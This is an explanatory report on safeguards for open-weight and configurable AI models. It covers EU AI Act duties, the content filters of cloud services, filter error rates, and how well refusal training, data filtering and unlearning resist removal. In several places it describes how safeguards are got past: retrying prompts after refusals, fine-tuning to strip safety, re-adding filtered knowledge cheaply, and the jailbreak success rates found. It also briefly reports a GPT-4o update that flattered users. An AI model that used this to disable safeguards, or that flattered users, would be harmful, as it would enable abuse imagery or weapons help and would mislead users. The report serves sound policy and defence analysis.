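# Documentation, logging and runtime safeguards for open-weight and configurable AI models

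## Who controls an AI model after release

Governments increasingly require the companies that build artificial intelligence to document their models, keep records of use and install safeguards against harmful output. Most of these duties are based on the assumption that the company still runs the model. That assumption fails for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. With a configurable service, the developer or a host (a company that stores models for download or runs them for others) still operates the model, but some customers can lower or turn off its safety settings. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and amended in July 2026, contains the most detailed rules for both situations. Who must comply depends on who supplies the model, in what form, who uses it and for what purpose.

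### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

A modern AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text, images or code, and afterwards they determine how it turns a request into an answer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Changing a finished model usually costs a tiny fraction of that. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also teach it to stop refusing harmful requests.

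Developers choose how much access to give others. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale that starts with models outsiders cannot access. The next models on the scale are available through a website or app, like the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, which lets other software send requests. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are further along the scale. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training code and data and places no restrictions on use.

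People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of the term, expects developers to disclose how they assembled the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this information.

A permissive licence lets people use, change and pass on the model under light conditions, such as crediting the author. A restrictive one, like Meta's for Llama, adds limits. To count as open-source under the AI Act, a licence must allow free access, use, modification and distribution. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, or requires buying a further licence once a product passes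 a certain number of users. A licensor may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

The Act's test also requires the developer to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. A model can therefore count as open source under EU law but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition, and a model that anyone can download may meet neither definition. A clause against sexual images of real people may legally bind the user, but it does not physically prevent a downloader from using the model to make them.

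### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Some safeguards are part of the model. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, and they can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Other safeguards are separate software or company procedures, such as runtime filters that check requests or outputs and can block them, monitoring for misuse, and account bans.

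Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without its filter, because the filter is a separate program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Refusal training takes more effort to undo, though often not much. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of recent open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its report on the tests, says that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past this by trying again a few times, without changing the weights. Other people do change the weights, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

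### One image generator, three releases

Suppose a company trains an image generator and releases it in three ways.

- A: The company runs the generator on its own website. Every request passes through filters that no user can change.
- B: The company offers the generator to businesses through a cloud service. The filters are on by default, and a business customer can turn them off, for instance to make anatomical pictures for a medical textbook.
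- C: The company publishes the weights for download, along with a separate filter program that the user can delete.

The model is the same each time, yet the company's position afterwards differs sharply.

| What the company can do after release | A: own website | B: cloud service | C: downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Yes, within its contracts; it may not know its customers' own users | No |
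| Change or repair the model | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, for everyone at once | Only by publishing a new version, which users may ignore |
| Block a user | Yes | Yes, by closing the business customer's account | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | It can stop offering the file; existing copies keep working |
| Decide whether the filter runs | Yes | It delegates this to the customer but can take it back | No |

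To a customer who has switched off the filters, a hosted model with configurable filters looks like an open-weight model. For the company, it is much closer to a hosted model with fixed filters. The company still runs the model, directly or through a cloud host, so it can restore a filter or cut off a customer who abuses the setting. A regulator who wants the filter back on can order the company to restore it. With an open-weight model, nobody can restore filters or cut off access for all copies at once.

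In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year and that was downloaded over three million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

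Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub can make a withdrawn model harder to find by removing it, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one stored or re-uploaded copy. A and B carry a similar risk, because the company loses control if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

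Casper and colleagues, citing earlier investigations, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who build these variants don't need an account with the original developer, and the developer has no usage records that could reveal them.

### Why release weights at all

The features that take control away from the developer give it to users, many of whom have good reasons to want it. A hospital or law firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending data to an outside company. It can also rely on the model staying the same because, as AISI points out, providers cannot alter or discontinue a copy already in use. Researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that an API does not allow. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close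 to the best of its time, and some of AISI's own safety work requires access to weights.

Openness also spreads the technology beyond the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. Mozilla, which has an interest in promoting open source, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone.

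Open models can also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated from advertised prices that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that got about as far in the attack. Such savings put pressure on companies that sell closed models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States could not outcompete Chinese open models with closed ones alone. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and he wants the US government to fund safer American ones instead of banning open models.

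Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of control depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk. For stronger models, they describe a test of marginal risk, based on how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. The test is reasonable for a single decision, but a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

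### How far open models trail closed ones

By general measures, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a closed model had first matched each open model's score on a combined capability index. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

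The gap between open and closed models looks wider in hacking, where a lost safeguard matters more than in most fields. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current open leader. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell well short of the top American models on offensive tasks and helped develop exploits without refusing.

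These estimates may understate how far open models trail closed ones, because developers can tune a model to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared results on public and private tests, and the private results suggested a gap almost twice as large. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts for open models, and some hosts may serve degraded versions. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

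Even doubling the estimate gives a lag of roughly six months to a little over a year. For about that long, people can use a new capability only through a developer's monitoring and filters, before they can download a model with a comparable capability and run it without them. All of these figures are for language models and do not show how open image generators compare.

### Models, systems and roles in the AI Act

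The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. The European Commission counts a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP). An AI system is a usable product built on a model. Under recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

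Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act's definitions of the two roles that matter most, provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes supplying it for free, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as EU providers when they supply the EU market.

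In release A, the company is the provider of both the model and the system, so both sets of rules apply to it. A design studio that uses the website to make advertisements is a deployer.

In release B, the company remains the provider of the model. A business customer that builds the generator into a photo app and sells the app under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and has separate duties. If the company's cloud service is a finished product with an interface, a customer that only uses it in-house is a deployer.

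In release C, the company is again the provider of the model, assuming it releases the weights in the course of business. Whether it also provides a system depends on what comes with the weights. A file of weights alone is a model, but a package that includes a window for typing prompts looks like a system. Neither the definition nor recital 97 makes clear whether weights released with a filter and a short script to run them are a system. This matters because the Act's bans on certain practices and its rules on marking AI output apply to systems.

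A developer outside the EU can also avoid the provider role by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act exempts individuals who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations of deployers. Someone who downloads an image generator, deletes its filter and makes pictures for personal use therefore has no deployer's duties under the Act, although criminal law still applies to what they make.

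Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk (as many hiring tools are) or fall under Article 5, on prohibited practices, or Article 50, on transparency. These exceptions remove most of the exemption for an image generator. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 5 has covered certain systems that can produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and Article 50 includes the duty to mark AI-generated images. If C counts as a system, an open-source licence does not exempt the company from either article. If C is only a model, Article 2(12) does not apply, and the company can claim only a separate exemption from part of the documentation duties.

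## How runtime filters work and who can switch them off

A company that hosts a model usually checks each request at several points, and its customers can change only some of these checks. In release B, a business customer can turn off the image generator's filters. The effect depends on which checks the switch controls and which others the company keeps running.

### One request from start to finish

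Suppose a medical publisher asks an image generator on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a picture of an autopsy. Separate classification models check the request before it reaches the generator. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four categories of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), each with four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). Other detectors give a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether the prompt is a jailbreak, which is an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

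The publisher's request would probably pass, because Microsoft rates violent terms in a medical context as safe. The classifiers then check the generated picture. Microsoft rates images of surgical treatment as safe but images of an autopsy as medium-severity violence, and the default setting blocks anything rated medium or above. The publisher would therefore get an error message naming the category instead of the picture.

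The service can block the picture, pass it on, or pass it on with an annotation, a label containing the classifier's findings that the customer's own software can read. The customer can then hide the picture, send it to an editor or ignore the label.

AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, need more checks. Microsoft has added trial versions of two checks, one that scans what an agent sends to a tool and one that scans what the tool returns. An agent's filter settings replace those of the underlying model. If a customer turns on violence checks for the user's input and the agent's final answer but not for tool calls, no filter will scan violent material that the agent sends to a tool.

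A slower system looks for patterns across a customer's requests. Microsoft considers how often its classifiers find harmful content and how severe it is. When the pattern looks suspicious, the system may select a sample of prompts and outputs for review, first by software that includes AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. Microsoft says it may slow down or suspend an account for severe or recurring abuse. This review happens too late to stop the original picture, but it can prevent later ones.

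### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for customers of its cloud service, gives an example of a blocked answer that scored 0.95 out of 1 for the probability of being dangerous and 0.43 for severity. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, distinguishes probability from severity with an example in which "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the slashing more severe. The Gemini API blocks content based on probability alone. Google Cloud's API uses both scores by default, while its web console uses only probability, so settings that look equivalent can block different things.

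Strict thresholds catch harmless material. In one of Google's code examples, a model is told to be as mean as possible and asked for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of 0.72 and, at the strictest setting, blocks it. A setting that blocked only high scores would have let it through.

Even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

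| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a filter screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 10,940 in total, and only 950 of those blocks, or about 9%, are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong blocks. If 100,000 of the million requests were harmful, about 91% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

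Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but increases the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the others. It stops 40 more harmful requests a day but also blocks 19,980 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if each missed request could help someone build a weapon, but may not be if the filter is meant to catch swearing.

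The 1% is also an average, and some users are wrongly blocked more often than others. Most people never ask for anything that resembles harmful content, but forensic pathologists, crime novelists and social media moderators do so all day. If the filter wrongly blocked 300 of a publisher's 1,000 daily requests for forensic pictures, the service's overall error rate would hardly change, but the publisher could not do its work. Professionals who ask for looser filters often have this problem, and a company that looks only at its average error rate will miss it.

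Counting blocks per account helps to separate abusers from unlucky users. If the errors of the filter above are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests has about a one in a thousand chance of three or more blocks, while someone who sends 20 harmful requests should expect 19 blocks. The filter's errors are not independent for the pathologist, because the same feature of the work triggers it repeatedly. On block counts alone, the pathologist looks like an abuser, and a human reviewer or a prior check on the customer may be the only way to tell them apart.

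Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an attack will get through. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. Real attackers, however, learn from their failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. That figure comes from developers' reports on models released up to July 2025 and covers safeguards in general, including refusal training. Microsoft warns that the quality of its text classifiers for the four harm categories may vary outside the eight languages in which it trained and tested them.

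Anthropic has published some of the more detailed measurements of how accurate filters are and how much computing they use. In early 2025 it reported that classifiers on a Claude model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and took 23.7% more computing to run. In January 2026 the company described a system in which a light check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a heavier check. That system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the heavier check on every exchange.

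If the filter in the worked example wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests and still caught 95% of harmful ones, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. But Anthropic built its classifiers mainly for chemical, biological and similar weapons. A general filter for violence or nudity is harder to get right, because the same picture can be acceptable in a textbook but not in a children's app.

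### What customers can change on three services

On Azure, every customer can adjust the severity thresholds. The medical publisher could set the violence filter to block only high-severity images and get its autopsy pictures without Microsoft's approval. It would need approval to turn a harm filter off completely or to receive annotations without blocking. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. According to Microsoft's guide for the older version of the Azure portal, customers cannot currently acquire managed status. A small publisher may therefore be unable to apply.

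Customers can switch off other Azure detectors without approval, including the one for jailbreaks, even though it is meant to protect the other safeguards. They can also override the usual filter configuration for a single request, so a record of the usual configuration would not prove which filter had run.

The Google guide lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All of them are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, a setting that Azure customers would have to apply for. Google says this is because the models are safe enough for most uses without the filters.

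The two "off" settings differ because Google keeps some filters that no customer can turn off. It always blocks content that endangers children, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the permanent protections. On Google Cloud, the fixed filters also cover personally identifiable information. Google Cloud restricts access to one option, which removes blocking but still returns the scores. Customers who turn the adjustable filters off instead get no scores to use in their own checks.

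Developers using the API for FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, cannot adjust or remove the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They can adjust filters for other material, such as gore, to suit their product.

| | Azure | Gemini API | FLUX API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Adjustable filters off | Filters on prompts, uploaded images and outputs |
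| What customers can change | Thresholds freely; harm filters off only with approval | All adjustable filters, including off | Filters for gore and some other content |
| What stays on | No harm category named in the settings guide | Protections for child safety and against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | Filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Monitoring of accounts | Automated review; human review unless the customer has approval to stop it | Automated scans, then manual review | Possible bans for intentional, repeated violations |

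The FLUX arrangement is the easiest to defend for an image generator. A medical publisher may need gore, but no publisher needs sexual images of people who have not consented. Azure's single sexual category covers everything from nudity in art to child abuse material. An approved customer can turn off the whole category, although Microsoft's code of conduct still forbids the abuse material.

### Monitoring after the filter is off

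Turning off a filter does not usually turn off monitoring. Microsoft has a separate application for customers who want less monitoring, typically because their prompts contain confidential material. If Microsoft approves the application, it stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring, and its employees stop reviewing them. Automated review may continue as requests come in, and if it detects severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. A customer approved for both unfiltered use and reduced monitoring can run an unfiltered model without Microsoft storing prompts or outputs for human review.

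On the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to help detect misuse. For ordinary Google models on its cloud service, Google may log prompts only after a classifier flags suspicious activity, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For the most capable models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the model's developer agrees to an exemption.

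Google also ties closer monitoring to some forms of wider access. The stricter logging applies to recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google's own "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon also has special logging terms, although the logs stay in the customer's environment. This seems better than removing both filters and human review, because a security team gets help with work that a filter might mistake for an attack, and the company still has a way to notice if the work becomes one.

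### Filters released with open weights

Developers can give away filters as well as models. Meta's Llama Guard is a downloadable language model that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the deployer writes. A games company could permit fictional violence and forbid real threats, then change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that gpt-oss-safeguard takes more time and computing power than a simpler classifier, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate.

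Such guard models save a willing deployer much work. A hospital that runs a downloaded chatbot can put a guard model in front of the chatbot and choose the thresholds. The tools for the most serious image abuse are already fairly good. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describe the science of child safety and image-based abuse as comparatively mature. They see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove.

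A user who does not want a guard model can leave it switched off or never download it. Casper and colleagues say such filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights, but for this reason they leave the filters out of their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open models.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the information page for a downloadable image generator, offers filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content at both input and output. Its sample code for running the model on a home graphics card contains no explicit filtering step, so someone who wants the filter has to know about it and add it. On the company's own API, the filters run automatically.

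### Licences that require a filter

Black Forest Labs tries to close this gap by contract. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows use of the model only if the user maintains filters against unlawful or infringing content, or reviews the output for such content before distributing or displaying it. The company's own filters are one option, so a user can delete them and still comply by installing others or checking every picture. Another clause forbids removing any "security or protection" that the company uses with the model. That clause might cover the supplied filters if read broadly, but this reading would be hard to reconcile with a condition that makes them optional.

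The licence ends automatically if the user breaks it, and the user must then stop using the model. Users must also cover the company's losses from claims that arise from their use, including from a failure to install a required filter. These terms may worry a business with assets and a legal department, but they mean little to an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer. Only the company can enforce the filter condition, because the licence gives no rights to third parties. Someone who appears in a fake sexual image therefore cannot use the licence to sue the person who removed the filter, though they may have other claims under national law.

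Black Forest Labs has to find a breach before it can enforce its licence. It asks people who download FLUX.2 [dev] from Hugging Face to share their contact details and accept the terms. It may approach known deployers at random to check that they have a filter or a review process, and it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. Hugging Face counted 223,253 downloads of the model in one month. Random checks can reach at most a small share of those users, and they miss people who got a copy from someone else. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence but does not have to record who received it.

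Paying customers are easier to supervise because the developer knows who they are and can threaten to withdraw something they have paid for. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) contain the same choice between filtering and review, and let the company insist on reasonable filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must report usage data, such as the number of images they generate, or run software that reports it. They may not offer the model to others through an API, and they must delete it when the licence ends. But a count of images does not show whether a filter checked them. An audit right or a signed report from the filter would provide better evidence.

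Licence terms can change from one model to the next, so the filter condition for an older FLUX model may not apply to a newer one. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a new open-weight image generator in October under a different licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

### Company policy and legal duty

Most of the settings described here are company policy. The EU AI Act imposes no general duty to filter every request or output, and it does not require Microsoft to demand an application form or Google to leave its adjustable filters off. Companies can change these policies at any time, subject to their contracts. The Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, and a filter is one way to do so.

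The Act comes closest to requiring a filter in its July 2026 ban on certain image systems that lack adequate safeguards. The EU adopted the ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people. Providers of those systems can no longer decide on purely commercial grounds which filters customers can switch off. The filters that customers cannot switch off on Black Forest Labs' API cover much the same material as the ban.

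China regulates the running service more directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require anyone who offers such a service to the public to act when they find illegal content, for example by stopping its generation, and to report it to the authorities. A company that offers a downloaded model to the Chinese public must also comply. The rules do not apply to someone who runs the same weights at home and offers no service to the public.

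## Safeguards built into the weights and how well they last

Once someone has downloaded a model and left out its filter, only the safeguards built into the weights remain. These are refusal training, training data filtering, and unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from the finished model. A watermark in the weights can help trace a model, but it does not stop harmful output.

None of these safeguards is permanent, but they differ in tamper resistance, which is how much computing power, data and skill it takes to undo them.

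### Refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent may still contain the chemistry from its training data, so someone who wants an answer only has to change how the model responds. Casper and colleagues report that testers have consistently undone safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

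Many people share the models they have modified. The best current count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold a model or dataset) linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets.

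10a Labs' count could be too high or too low, because it searched by keyword and sorted the results with a language model without checking the model's accuracy against human judgement. It also left out private collections and other hosting sites. Lin, Li and colleagues had earlier counted 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). The two teams used different methods, so comparing their totals does not reveal a trend. However, 10a Labs' monthly figures show that people published about 89 original modified models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

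Some of these models have legitimate uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built on them and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious; the rest could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests no longer needs the skill to make one, because thousands are available to download.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Before training a model, developers can filter the data by finding and removing material on a particular hazard. Someone who downloads the finished model cannot then get that knowledge by changing how the model responds. They have to train the model further on suitable material.

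In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A simple program first checked every document against a list of suspect terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents passed. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then read the rest to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

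The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored at chance level on the hazardous topics in a test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this attack through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

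Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless page may contain a few hazardous sentences and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore hid individual words and kept the rest of the page. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With word-level filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document-level filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

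Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models in these experiments, but leading open models are far larger than the ones tested. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. A few missed documents might be enough to teach them the subject.

Filtering can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) measured this damage when removing knowledge of biology, with medicine, chemistry and the environment as the neighbouring subjects. It expressed lost performance as a share of training compute. On the neighbouring subjects, the loss was 67% with a strict filter and 7% with a weak one, while general knowledge was unaffected. The paper's alternative method concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete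 before release. Its loss was 38% on the neighbouring subjects and 5% on general knowledge. The developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

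The dataset may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used one from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and material for a real weapon could be harder to assemble. But this difficulty protects a model only until someone compiles a dataset or publishes a retrained model, which others can then copy at almost no cost.

Fine-tuning on public data can largely undo data filtering in biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences from a public database, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, on a model with 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79.

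A filtered model may also infer some of what its developers left out. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal signals predicted the virulence of influenza strains 77% better than a general language model's did. This comparison was not with an unfiltered Evo 2, so it does not show how much the filter reduced that ability.

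Users can also supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models could use it. An open model connected to a search engine can find such documents itself. This ability might not help an attacker much, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks background knowledge of a subject searches as well as one that has it.

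On a hosted service, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model for everyone and give only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive documents.

Casper and colleagues cite a worse result for OpenAI's gpt-oss, on which Wallace and others found one form of filtering ineffective. The filter may have missed too much, or the model may have been capable enough to work out what was removed. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they spent on filtering. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can work, but a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that the filtering worked.

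### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is attractive because the developer does not have to train a new model from scratch. In one common method, the developer trains the model further to scramble its internal representation of a chosen topic, while trying to preserve everything else. Tamper-resistant training goes further by simulating attacks on the model and adjusting the weights so that those attacks make less progress.

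These methods have done much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' papers. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps in tests by other teams. One step can cover many examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks. However, Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

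One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks. A defence that stops one type of fine-tuning may fail when the attacker changes the settings or alters the weights in another way.

Unlearning can also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. A law firm that adapts a model to its own documents could remove such a safeguard without knowing it.

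The two approaches work better together. When O'Brien and colleagues added the same type of safeguard to filtered models, the models resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents still defeated every combination the researchers tested.

More recent work applies suppression during the original training. Ordinary training steps adjust the weights to make text easier to predict. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary steps for one step that made such text harder to predict. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed twenty times as much text as with filtering alone. The figure was only three times for their smallest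 model, so the advantage may grow further with size.

The protection was still small in absolute terms, since the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

| Safeguard | What the researchers measured | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | Answers to questions about hazardous biology | Substantial resistance through about 300 million tokens |
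| Filtering, 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | Prediction of viral proteins | Recovery after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Filtering, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Prediction of medical text | Recovery after 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering and unlearning, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Prediction of medical text | Recovery after 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering and suppression, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Prediction of medical text | Recovery after 2.09 million tokens |

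Filtering appears to last 3,000 times longer in the first row than in the third, but the experiments used different models, subjects and tests. A model may regain the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. A claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens of further training therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

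### Why filtering suits some harms better than others

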